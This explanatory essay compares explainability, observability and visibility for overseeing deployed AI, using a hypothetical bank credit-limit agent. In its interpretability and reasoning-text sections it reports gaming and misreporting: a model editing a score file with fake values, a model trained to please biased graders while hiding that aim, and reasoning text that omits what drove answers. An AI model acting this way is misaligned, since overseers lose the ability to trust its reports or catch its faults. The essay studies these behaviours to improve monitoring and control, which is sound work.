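# Explainability, observability and visibility in the operational oversight of AI systems

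## The three terms and what operational oversight requires

Operational oversight of an AI system means noticing and judging what the system does once an organisation has put it to use, stopping or correcting it, and later accounting for what it did. Discussions of this work use three main terms. Explainability is how well people can get a true and understandable account of why a model produced an output. Observability is how well someone can infer what happened inside a system from what it emits, such as logs. Visibility covers both information about who uses AI systems, where, why and how, and the question of who can access that information.

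People who run AI systems often use explainability, observability and visibility interchangeably. A practical dispute underlies the terminology. Some people think overseers need to understand a model's internals, meaning its weights and the activations it computes while it runs. Others would rather give overseers a decision trail, a record that links a decision to its inputs, versions, rules, authority, action, approvals and outcome.

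A hypothetical case helps distinguish the three terms. A bank runs an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. The agent reads a customer's file, calls a scoring model that estimates how likely she is to repay, retrieves the bank's lending policy and raises her credit limit from £2,000 to £6,000. The current policy requires a human to approve any limit above £5,000, but the agent retrieved an outdated version that set the threshold at £10,000. The change therefore went through without approval, and no lending officer saw it.

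Somebody at the bank might ask why the score was high. The answer concerns the scoring model and the customer, who perhaps had a rise in salary and a clean repayment record. That answer could be correct and still leave the fault undiscovered, because there was nothing wrong with the score.

An engineer would more likely ask what the agent did. A trace records the operations in one run in time order, in this case the file, the score, the policy retrieval and the limit change. It exposes the fault only if the retrieval entry includes the policy's version.

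The bank also may not have known that an agent with permission to change credit limits was running. If the lending team set it up and told nobody, the risk department had no reason to look for a trace, however good the trace was.

The case involves two models, so "why" is ambiguous. The scoring model produced a number, and a language model, which the bank as deployer may well rent from an outside provider, chose the steps. A perfect explanation of the number would not explain the choice of steps, and much of the reason for that choice was in a document rather than in either model.

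| Term | Question in the bank's case | Object | Typical evidence | Usual audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Why was the score high? | An output of a model | Estimates of how much each input contributed; a model's reasoning text; studies of model internals | The customer, staff who must defend the decision, specialists who validate models |
| Observability | What did the agent do? | A run of the system, or its behaviour over many runs | Traces, logs, metrics | Engineers and operators |
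| Visibility | Did the bank know that an agent with this permission was running? | The systems in use, their users and their permissions | Inventories, identifiers for agents, records of access and use | Management, risk and compliance staff, regulators |

### The four tasks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so even a complete log does not make oversight more effective if nobody reads it.

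Gaube and colleagues describe the work as a loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, which changes what they monitor next. The four tasks of operational oversight (notice, judge, intervene, account afterwards) are adapted from this loop. Judging combines assessing the risk and deciding what to do, since both draw on much the same facts. Gaube and colleagues include accounting in the decision step, where overseers use a template to record a rationale for audit. Here it is a separate task, because the people who demand an account are often outsiders who arrive months later and have to rely on whatever records survive.

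Gaube and colleagues treat noticing as a signal detection problem, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong amid mostly ordinary activity. Overseers can fail because a cue never reaches them, because they overlook it, or because they misread it. Cues are less useful when they arrive late or are scattered across several systems. The bank could easily have that problem, because the policy version is in a document store, the new limit is in the account system, and the approvals are in a third system. A dashboard of error rates and response times would show the agent working normally, since every call succeeded. To notice the fault, an overseer first has to know that the agent exists, and then needs a timely signal and a benchmark to compare it with. A simple alert on any limit above £5,000 with no approval attached would have been enough here.

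If the alert fires, the overseer has to judge whether there is a problem and how large it is. She needs to know the rule in force that day, the rule the agent applied, the facts about the customer, and roughly how many other customers the same error affected. An explanation of the score might even mislead her, because a well-supported score makes the higher limit look sensible. It may have been sensible as a lending decision, but it had not been approved.

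Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers part of this task. It expects the overseers of high-risk systems to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. But Gaube and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, conclude that neither explainability nor transparency guarantees real understanding or reliable intervention.

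Under the same article, overseers must be able to intervene by disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and by bringing the system to a safe halt. Gaube and colleagues add two preconditions. The overseer must be capable of acting, which includes having authority, skill and a correct picture of the situation, and the action must be feasible at that moment. She therefore needs information about the controls, including who may suspend the agent and what else stops if she does. She also needs to know the present state of the account, because if the customer has already borrowed £4,000, putting the limit back to £2,000 leaves the customer £2,000 over it.

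The right intervention also depends on who makes it. A lending officer can correct this one limit, engineers can remove the outdated policy from the document store, and a compliance officer can order a review of every limit the agent has raised since the policy changed. Gaube and colleagues call these layers real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The lending officer needs the details of one account, while the engineers and the compliance officer need data on many accounts.

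Splitting the work in this way can diffuse responsibility. When the researchers tried their template on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed this risk between two designated overseers. They are more worried about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, because these create an illusion of human control.

Accounting for an action afterwards requires more than the event record that engineers use. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the authority, the policy, the change and the responsible actor to a procedure for questioning the action and altering its consequences. The bank's trace may show exactly when the limit rose. A customer who complains, or an auditor, will want to know who allowed the agent to change limits, which policy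 was supposed to apply, who is responsible for the mistake and how to get it corrected.

The paper also does not recommend logging everything. An exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to a user or unavailable to the person affected, and it can collect more data on staff and customers than the dispute requires. This seems right, and it is a reason to avoid the habit of answering every failure of oversight with another logging requirement.

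### Neighbouring words and unsettled usage

Five other terms often appear in the same discussions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines interpretability in its glossary as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it generated a particular output. Transparency, following *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework, is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Monitoring is the ongoing tracking of a deployed system's performance and effects. Traceability is the ability to follow an output or action back through the steps, data and versions that led to it. Auditability is the degree to which a reviewer can use evidence to check whether a system complied with a given rule.

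Actual usage is much messier. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used. They explain in a footnote that they prefer the word to "transparency" only because they believe it is somewhat more common in a regulatory context. The same footnote draws one of the clearer distinctions between these two words and explainability, which it treats as whether "one can understand why" a system produced a given output.

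"Why" thus has different meanings under visibility and explainability. Under visibility it seems to mean the purpose of the use, which for the bank is quicker decisions on credit limits, while under explainability it means the cause of an output. The distinction matters especially for a bank because Chan and colleagues include agents that an organisation builds and runs only for itself, and they name banks among the organisations where visibility into such agents may be especially important.

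NIST defines the terms differently. It associates transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability with "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. *Why Your AI Agent's Logs Aren't Earning Trust* (Kukreja, 2026), an article written for software developers and sponsored by a company that is building explainability into its products, associates observability with what happened and explainability with why. NIST would therefore class the trace of the bank's agent as transparency and the question about the score as interpretability, while Kukreja would class them as observability and explainability. NIST is revising its framework, so its definitions may change.

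Other writers treat one term as including the others. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people often use interpretability and explainability interchangeably, and treats both as components of transparency. Recital 27 of the AI Act, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, also places explainability under transparency, but pairs it with traceability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups the European, American and Chinese requirements under "legibility", and holds that for agents they extend to explaining real-world outcomes as well as outputs and plans.

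Observability is the hardest of the three terms to separate from the others. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from the open-source project whose tools many software teams use to collect traces, describes observability as asking questions about a system "without knowing its inner workings". The same opening paragraph says observability helps answer the question "Why is this happening?" That is reasonable for ordinary software, where a slow database often causes a slow web page and a trace can show it. It is much less clear that a trace can show why a language model took one step rather than another. *What is AI observability?* (Robertson and Kosinski, 2025), written for IBM, which sells observability products, goes further and offers administrators "better insight into AI models' inner workings". It also cites a survey in which nearly half of the executives complained of a lack of "visibility"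 into how agents make decisions, which is not how Chan and colleagues use the word.

Explainability is also being extended into areas that observability covers. *From Features to Actions* (2026) starts from the traditional setting, in which a model maps an input *x* to a prediction *y* = *f*(*x*) and an explanation concerns that one prediction. For agents, it widens explainability to the whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, including tool calls. Kukreja similarly describes layers of explanation, from "did it work?" down to the activity of individual neurons. One layer is a log of tools, parameters and results, which fits the article's own definition of observability. People who began with software telemetry seem to be moving towards the model, while those who began with the model are moving towards the wider system. Both groups now cover the agent's tool calls, but they use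 different terms for this work.

These distinctions matter mainly because the terms end up in contracts and requirements. A bank that asks a supplier for "explainability" may receive a log of tool calls. If it asks for "observability", it may get charts of token usage (how much text the model processes), model drift and response quality, which Robertson and Kosinski name as the three core measures for most such projects. Those charts would probably have looked normal on the day the agent retrieved the wrong policy. The log of tool executions, which Robertson and Kosinski also list, records what each tool returned, so it would have shown the outdated £10,000 threshold.

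## How explanations of a model's output work and when they can be trusted

If a customer asks the bank why her credit score was high, the bank will probably produce a list of numbers that divides the score among her characteristics. An explanation of why the language model chose the agent's steps might instead come from the activations inside the network, if they are accessible, or from the reasoning text the model wrote step by step before it acted.

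Any of these explanations can be convincing and still be wrong about what caused the output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its output, and plausible if it sounds right. There is no separate record of the model's reasoning to check an explanation against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change an input, a part of the network or the explanation itself, and see whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is faithful.

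### Feature attribution

Feature attribution starts from one input and one output, and gives each feature of the input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, probably the best-known method, takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who win a sum together might divide it fairly. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the thing to divide. Feature $i$ receives

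$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ take the customer's values. The term in square brackets is the change in the output when $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. In effect, the formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what $i$ contributes.

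Suppose the bank's scoring model uses only income and repayment history. It gives 0.50 with neither feature, 0.60 with income alone, 0.70 with repayment history alone, and 0.90 with both. Income adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 (from 0.70 to 0.90) when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.15. Repayment history adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.50 and 0.90.

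Much of the method's appeal comes from that exact sum. Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions: the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and a player's shares from two separate games add up to that player's share of the combined game.

The numbers are easy to misread, though. A lending officer who sees 0.15 next to income might conclude that the customer would have scored 0.75 with a typical income, but the score would have been 0.70. Together, the two features add 0.10 more to the score than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule splits that extra equally between them. An equal split is a sensible convention for dividing winnings among players, but it less obviously reflects what caused the score.

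A scoring model normally needs a number in every field, so to score a customer "without income", the software fills the gap with values from other customers, and somebody has to choose which customers to use. A salary of £45,000 might raise the score when compared with all of the bank's customers but lower it when compared with those whose limits the agent raised, even though the model and the customer are the same. Filling gaps in this way can also create unrealistic customers, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of mortgage payments, and it is unclear whether the model's scores for them are meaningful. The number of combinations to score grows quickly, from four with two features to over a million with 20, so SHAP software usually approximates the result.

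LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains the model's score for the customer by fitting a simpler model that approximates it for similar customers. It makes many slightly altered copies of the customer's data, collects the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, counting the closest copies most. The explanation is the weight given to each feature. These weights describe the simpler model, so they are only as good as its fit to the bank's model, which depends on how much the copies may differ from the customer's data. The bank can check the fit by comparing the two models' scores on new copies.

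A counterfactual explanation, in the form that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. If the agent only considers customers who score at least 0.80, this customer would have been excluded with a typical income, because she would have scored 0.70. A search would therefore look for the smallest fall in income that takes her below 0.80. Anyone with access to the model can verify the result by running the model on the altered input, which is an advantage over most explanations. But a typical repayment record would also have excluded her, with a score of 0.60. There are usually many true counterfactuals, so whoever picks one decides what the customer learns about the decision.

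Attribution methods have had mixed results in tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues examined methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should substantially change any explanation that depends on what the network has learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture. Those pictures looked reasonable because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

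Two years later, Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's owner could manipulate the explanations. Using datasets that included one of German loan applicants, they built classifiers that decided by race or gender when scoring real people, yet LIME and SHAP credited innocuous features. This was possible because both methods test a model on artificial inputs, and the owner can make the model treat those differently from real ones. This should worry a regulator who relies on explanations from the firm under inspection, but it is probably less of a concern for a bank's own engineers, who are trying to find a fault rather than hide one.

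*From Features to Actions* found that SHAP and LIME ranked features consistently in ordinary classification, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular agent's run. Consistency is useful, but a method can also be consistently wrong, as the unchanging pictures from 2018 were.

### Model internals

SHAP and LIME can work from inputs and outputs alone. Researchers who analyze a model's internals try to work out what its activations represent. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each piece of text.

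The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. The bank's provider might collect activations from thousands of prompts, label each prompt by whether the requested limit needs approval, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score any new run for that one concept. Probes need little enough compute that some developers use them as live monitors. But they only detect correlation, so a probe can pick up information that is in the activations but plays no part in the output.

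Another approach looks for features, which here means patterns of activation that represent concepts, not columns in a customer's file. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and approximates any given activation by adding a few of them together. This method doesn't require choosing the concepts in advance, but someone has to work out afterwards what each pattern means, normally by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

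A circuit is a set of such components and the connections through which they influence one another and the output. Researchers can draw the circuit for a single prompt as a graph showing which features fed into which. Of these three tools, circuits come closest to explaining why a model produced a particular output, but they take the most work.

Intervention is the test of faithfulness for all of these explanations. If a pattern stands for a concept the model is using, removing the pattern or replacing it with another should change the output predictably.

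Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many such interventions on Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce. For layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

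where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own final step, which turns vectors into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words. These are words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, across many contexts, whether or not the model is about to write them now.

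Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout from the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. After the swap, the appropriate new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

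This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the answer changed to match the edit. In a related experiment, the exchange mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The researchers suspect that the model sometimes represents a concept in a form that no single word captures.

They also compared the lens with probes. For 90 prompts, they built a probe for the unstated concept and split it into the part that the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore contributed little to the answer, which is a reason for caution about explaining a decision with a probe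 alone.

The lens's readout is also an incomplete guide to what affects a model's output. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout, and they replaced it with "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word was in the readout in every case but affected only some of the outputs. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no number appeared in the readout, so it was tracking line length in a way the lens did not detect.

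An operator who reads one decision through the lens therefore cannot be sure from a word's presence or absence whether the concept drove the output. Somebody has to perform the exchange on that decision to find out. This requires access to the network's activations, and a bank that rents its language model from a provider normally does not have that access.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a case that resembles real oversight. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The readout contained "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" at the sentence where it decided on the edit, which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that the model meant the fake data to look plausible. That interpretation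 may well be right, but "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for handling data, and a list of words does not show which sense applies. A log of file edits would have caught the edit, but the readout adds some evidence about intent, which matters for deciding whether to trust the model with the next task.

A model's internals may be better suited to answering questions about the model as a whole than about a single decision. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to please biased graders and to conceal that aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on neutral prompts, such as a multiplication, but never in those of a comparison model. A bank choosing a supplier would want this kind of result, but would depend on the supplier to provide it.

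Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the lens's limits. It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, the word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit, and it does not show how the concepts in a list relate to one another. Some of its readouts make no sense. The researchers do not claim that this kind of monitoring is sufficient, partly because a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the readable part of the network. Their main results also come from a company's work on its own models, although they released code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model.

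### Reasoning text

Reasoning text is much easier to obtain, since many models write it anyway, and anyone who can read can use it. The text is good evidence that the model wrote those words before it acted and that they became part of the input for whatever it produced next. Readers can easily confuse this record with the text's explanation of what caused the action, which may be false.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes what has become the standard test of that claim, run in 2025 by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers planted hints pointing to a particular answer in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two established exams for language models. The six types of hint included appeals to someone's opinion, visual patterns, metadata, and information the model should not use. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning text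 mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

The texts that left out the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so a long text may still omit what influenced the answer. Training the models with rewards for correct results made them mention hints a little more often, but the improvement levelled off. When that training led models to exploit hints for reward, their texts mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

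Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and several newer ones, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the reasoning text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Across the models, hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged least often (35.5%), followed by those that invited the model to agree with someone (53.9%).

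Faithfulness on this test varies widely between models, so a bank cannot reuse a figure from the model it used last year. The measured rate also depends on how the texts are classified. In other work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited agreement, two of the classifiers gave the same result barely more often than chance.

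Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress the acknowledgment. A keyword count cannot really establish suppression, because a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Even so, if the bank stores only the agent's closing message in the customer's file, it may discard the more informative part of the output.

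The main objection to the hint test is that it may measure the wrong thing. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the familiar result with three small open models. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that led to a switched answer did not mention the hint. But they argue that a text can omit one cause and describe others correctly, as any summary does. They would call such a text incomplete, and reserve "unfaithful" for one that misrepresents the computation.

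They applied two other tests to see whether the failed texts had any connection to the answer. In the filler test, they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. In the unlearning test, they adjusted the model's weights so that it lost one step of the reasoning, and checked whether the answer it gave without any reasoning text changed. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60% of the texts that had failed the hint test passed the filler test, and at least half of those on which the unlearning test could be run passed it. Gemma-3-4b did relatively well on the filler test and badly on the unlearning test. The word "faithful" evidently covers several properties that do not always occur together.

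Their most direct evidence for incompleteness comes from asking again. If the model generates $n$ texts that all end in the hinted answer, and $c$ of them mention the hint, then the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ texts picked at random is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 16 texts mention the hint, a single pick finds one of them 12.5% of the time, and a batch of eight includes at least one about 77% of the time. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the success rate rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b at 16 picks but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra picks made hardly any difference when the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

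The bank has only one explanation, from the run that changed the customer's limit. If it leaves out the deciding factor, it will mislead the lending officer who reads it, even though Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the text false. The hints that the model never mentioned, however many times it was run, were in the formatting of the input, which is also where a policy's version number tends to be.

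In mid-2025, Korbak and colleagues, a large group that included researchers from several rival AI companies, published a more hopeful position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. They argued that reasoning text can be useful for catching bad behaviour even when it is an imperfect account of the model's computation. On hard tasks, a model may need to write out intermediate steps because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each word. On easier tasks, it may write them out anyway, out of a habit learned from human writing. In both cases, the text may contain signs of trouble.

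The group did not expect models' written reasoning to stay readable by itself. According to Gizmodo, the paper, whose co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describes monitoring of this reasoning as "fragile". The text could become less readable if training rewards only results, or if it rewards reasoning for looking good. New designs might also let models do more of their work without writing anything down.

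OpenAI reported a decline about 14 months later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which compares the company's new flagship model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's tests use a second model as a monitor, which has to answer a question about Astra's behaviour on each task. For example, the monitor may be asked whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheats on a test. The monitor sees only the reasoning text, only the actions and final outputs, or everything.

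The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is essentially the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor could see only the reasoning text, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. It also generally did worse on Astra when it could see everything. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when comparing longer reasoning texts of equal length.

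In two of the tests, planted information shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning text gave a rationale that looked independent of it. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other concerned health questions to which the testers had added a patient's opinion. This is essentially the 2025 hint result again, in a far more capable model. In the health test, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the answers were a better guide to its influence than before, though the reasoning was a worse one. This reverses the pattern Young found, so a general rule about which text to trust seems unwise.

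The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it was given only actions and outputs. OpenAI considers part of this gain a real improvement, including the gain on health answers, and attributes other parts to imperfections in the tests.

OpenAI also measured how well each model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI would prefer these rates to be low. A high rate weakens the argument that reasoning text can be trusted because models are unable to shape it, but it does not show that a model misuses this ability.

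OpenAI maintains in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within security restrictions, and concedes that auditing now requires methods beyond reading the model's reasoning. Both claims could be true. That would still be awkward, because operators of a model that behaves better but is harder to check would have to place more trust in the supplier's own tests.

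Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times, so that the model can do more of its computation between one written word and the next. The safety experts Fortune describes feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until the reasoning became completely opaque, though they were not necessarily claiming that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

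In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) cite a warning that disclosed reasoning text can create an illusion of explainability. They instead derive explanations from the log of what the agent did.

### What each account could contribute to the £6,000 decision

SHAP would attribute 0.15 of the customer's score to income and 0.25 to repayment history. A lending officer could use this to defend the score to the customer. It would not explain the missing approval, because the approval rule is not an input to the scoring model. An investigator could instead apply an attribution method to the language model, using the words in its prompt as features. If that worked, it might assign a high weight to the £10,000 figure in the retrieved policy. That would be a useful clue, but those weights would not show that the policy was outdated.

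The bank would have to ask its provider to examine the model's internals. A readout taken just before the agent changed the limit might include words such as "below" or "threshold", which would suggest that the model had compared £6,000 with something. The provider could then replace the pattern for one threshold with the pattern for another and see whether the agent stopped to ask for approval. The bank can run a cruder version of this experiment itself, with much less effort. It can replace the old policy with the current one in a test copy of the system and run the agent again several times, since a language model's choices vary from run to run. If the agent now asks for approval every time, the bank has a good counterfactual explanation of the whole system without having looked inside either model.

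The reasoning text could be the quickest way to find the fault. The agent might have written that only increases above £10,000 need approval, so it will proceed with this one of £6,000. A lending officer who knows the current rule would spot the error immediately by comparing the figure with the policy, without having to settle whether the text is faithful. But the text might also be empty, or it might dwell accurately on the customer's salary and clean repayment record and leave the officer thinking that the increase was in order.

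Even the helpful version would not show that the bank had lowered the threshold to £5,000, when it did so, or why the agent could still retrieve the old document. Those facts are in the bank's systems.

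## How observability works, from control theory to agent traces

The bank can recover those facts later only if its systems emitted the necessary data at the time. Software engineers call this property observability. They took the word from control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines and industrial processes, where Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960. Kalman's definition is exact enough to check with a short calculation, which makes it a useful standard for judging the looser definition used in software.

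### Kalman's definition

Kalman describes a system by its state, a list of numbers containing everything about the present that affects what the system does next. An observer sees only the system's outputs, such as the readings of a few sensors. The system is observable if the observer can always work out the whole state from those outputs.

Suppose the state has $n$ numbers and changes in steps:

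$$x_{k+1} = A x_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, the matrix $A$ turns each state into the next one, and $C$ turns the state into the output $y_k$. If someone is also steering the system, the observer can subtract the known effect of the steering. The outputs are then $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on. Stacking the first $n$ of them gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} y_0 \\ y_1 \\ \vdots \\ y_{n-1} \end{bmatrix} = \mathcal{O}\,x_0, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

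The observer knows everything in this equation except $x_0$, so finding it means solving a set of simultaneous equations. They have a single solution exactly when the observability matrix $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning it has $n$ linearly independent rows. Further readings do not help, because every row they add is a linear combination of the existing rows.

Take a cart that rolls along a straight track at constant velocity. Its state consists of its position in metres and its velocity in metres per second, and every second the velocity adds to the position:

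$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

A sensor that measures position has $C = [\,1 \;\; 0\,]$, and one that measures velocity has $C = [\,0 \;\; 1\,]$. The two observability matrices are

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{position}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O}_{\text{velocity}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The position matrix has rank 2. If the sensor reads 3 metres and then 5 metres one second later, the velocity must be 2 metres per second, although no instrument measured it. The velocity matrix has rank 1, because its rows are the same. A speedometer reads 2, 2, 2 whether the cart started at 3 metres or at 300, so nobody can recover the position from those readings.

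More generally, if two states produce identical outputs, no amount of observing or analyzing those outputs can tell the states apart. Distinguishing them requires a different output. For the cart, a single reading of its position would be enough.

An observer may not need the whole state, though. Someone who enforces a speed limit needs only the velocity, which the speedometer measures. Control theorists call a system functionally observable if its measurements determine the quantities the observer wants, even if they don't determine the whole state. The test is to add the wanted quantity to $\mathcal{O}$ as an extra row and see whether the rank stays the same. With the speedometer, adding a row for velocity leaves the rank at 1, while adding a row for position raises it to 2. An overseer at the bank similarly needs only a few particular facts about a run.

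The calculation also assumes that $A$ is right. If the cart was speeding up, 2 metres per second would be only its average speed.

### What software engineers kept and changed

Software engineers kept the idea of inferring what happened inside a system from its outputs, but dropped the equations. Unlike Kalman's test, OpenTelemetry's definition doesn't require a complete description of how the system works. Programs emit little about their own operation unless a developer adds code to report it, which engineers call instrumentation. The resulting data, or telemetry, usually consists of metrics, logs and traces.

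A metric is a number that software measures repeatedly, such as the number of limit changes per hour or the share of tool calls that fail. Metrics take little storage and are convenient for alarms. But they combine many customers into one figure, so nobody can trace it back to a particular customer.

Logs are timestamped entries about individual events, such as "14:02:07 limit updated". They contain more detail, but a busy system handles many customers at once, so entries from different runs are interleaved.

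A trace records each operation in a run as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, a status and a set of named values called attributes. The span also contains an identifier for the whole trace and another for its parent, the span that started it. When one service calls another, it normally sends these identifiers with the request so the other service can attach its spans to the same trace. Software can then use the identifiers to reassemble the run as a tree. If a service doesn't pass the identifiers on, the tree breaks at that point.

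Monitoring in the older sense means watching signals chosen in advance, such as the error rate, and it works well for failures that people foresaw. *Observability Engineering* (Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda, 2022) associates observability with exploration, in which engineers ask questions that nobody anticipated when writing the code. Vendors have also used "observability" as a newer name for monitoring, so the distinction is less firm in practice.

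Once the bank discovers its fault, it will want to know which other increases above £5,000 followed a retrieval of the old policy. Nobody would have put that on a dashboard. An engineer can find out with one query if every trace includes the policy's version. If none does, she can add the version to future traces, but she can't recover it for past ones this way. The ability to answer new questions therefore still depends on earlier decisions about what to record.

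### The credit-limit run, span by span

Engineers can search traces from different tools together only if the tools use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes such names, which it calls semantic conventions, and has been extending them to generative AI. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. The names below come from the version in OpenTelemetry's main documentation before the move, so some may change.

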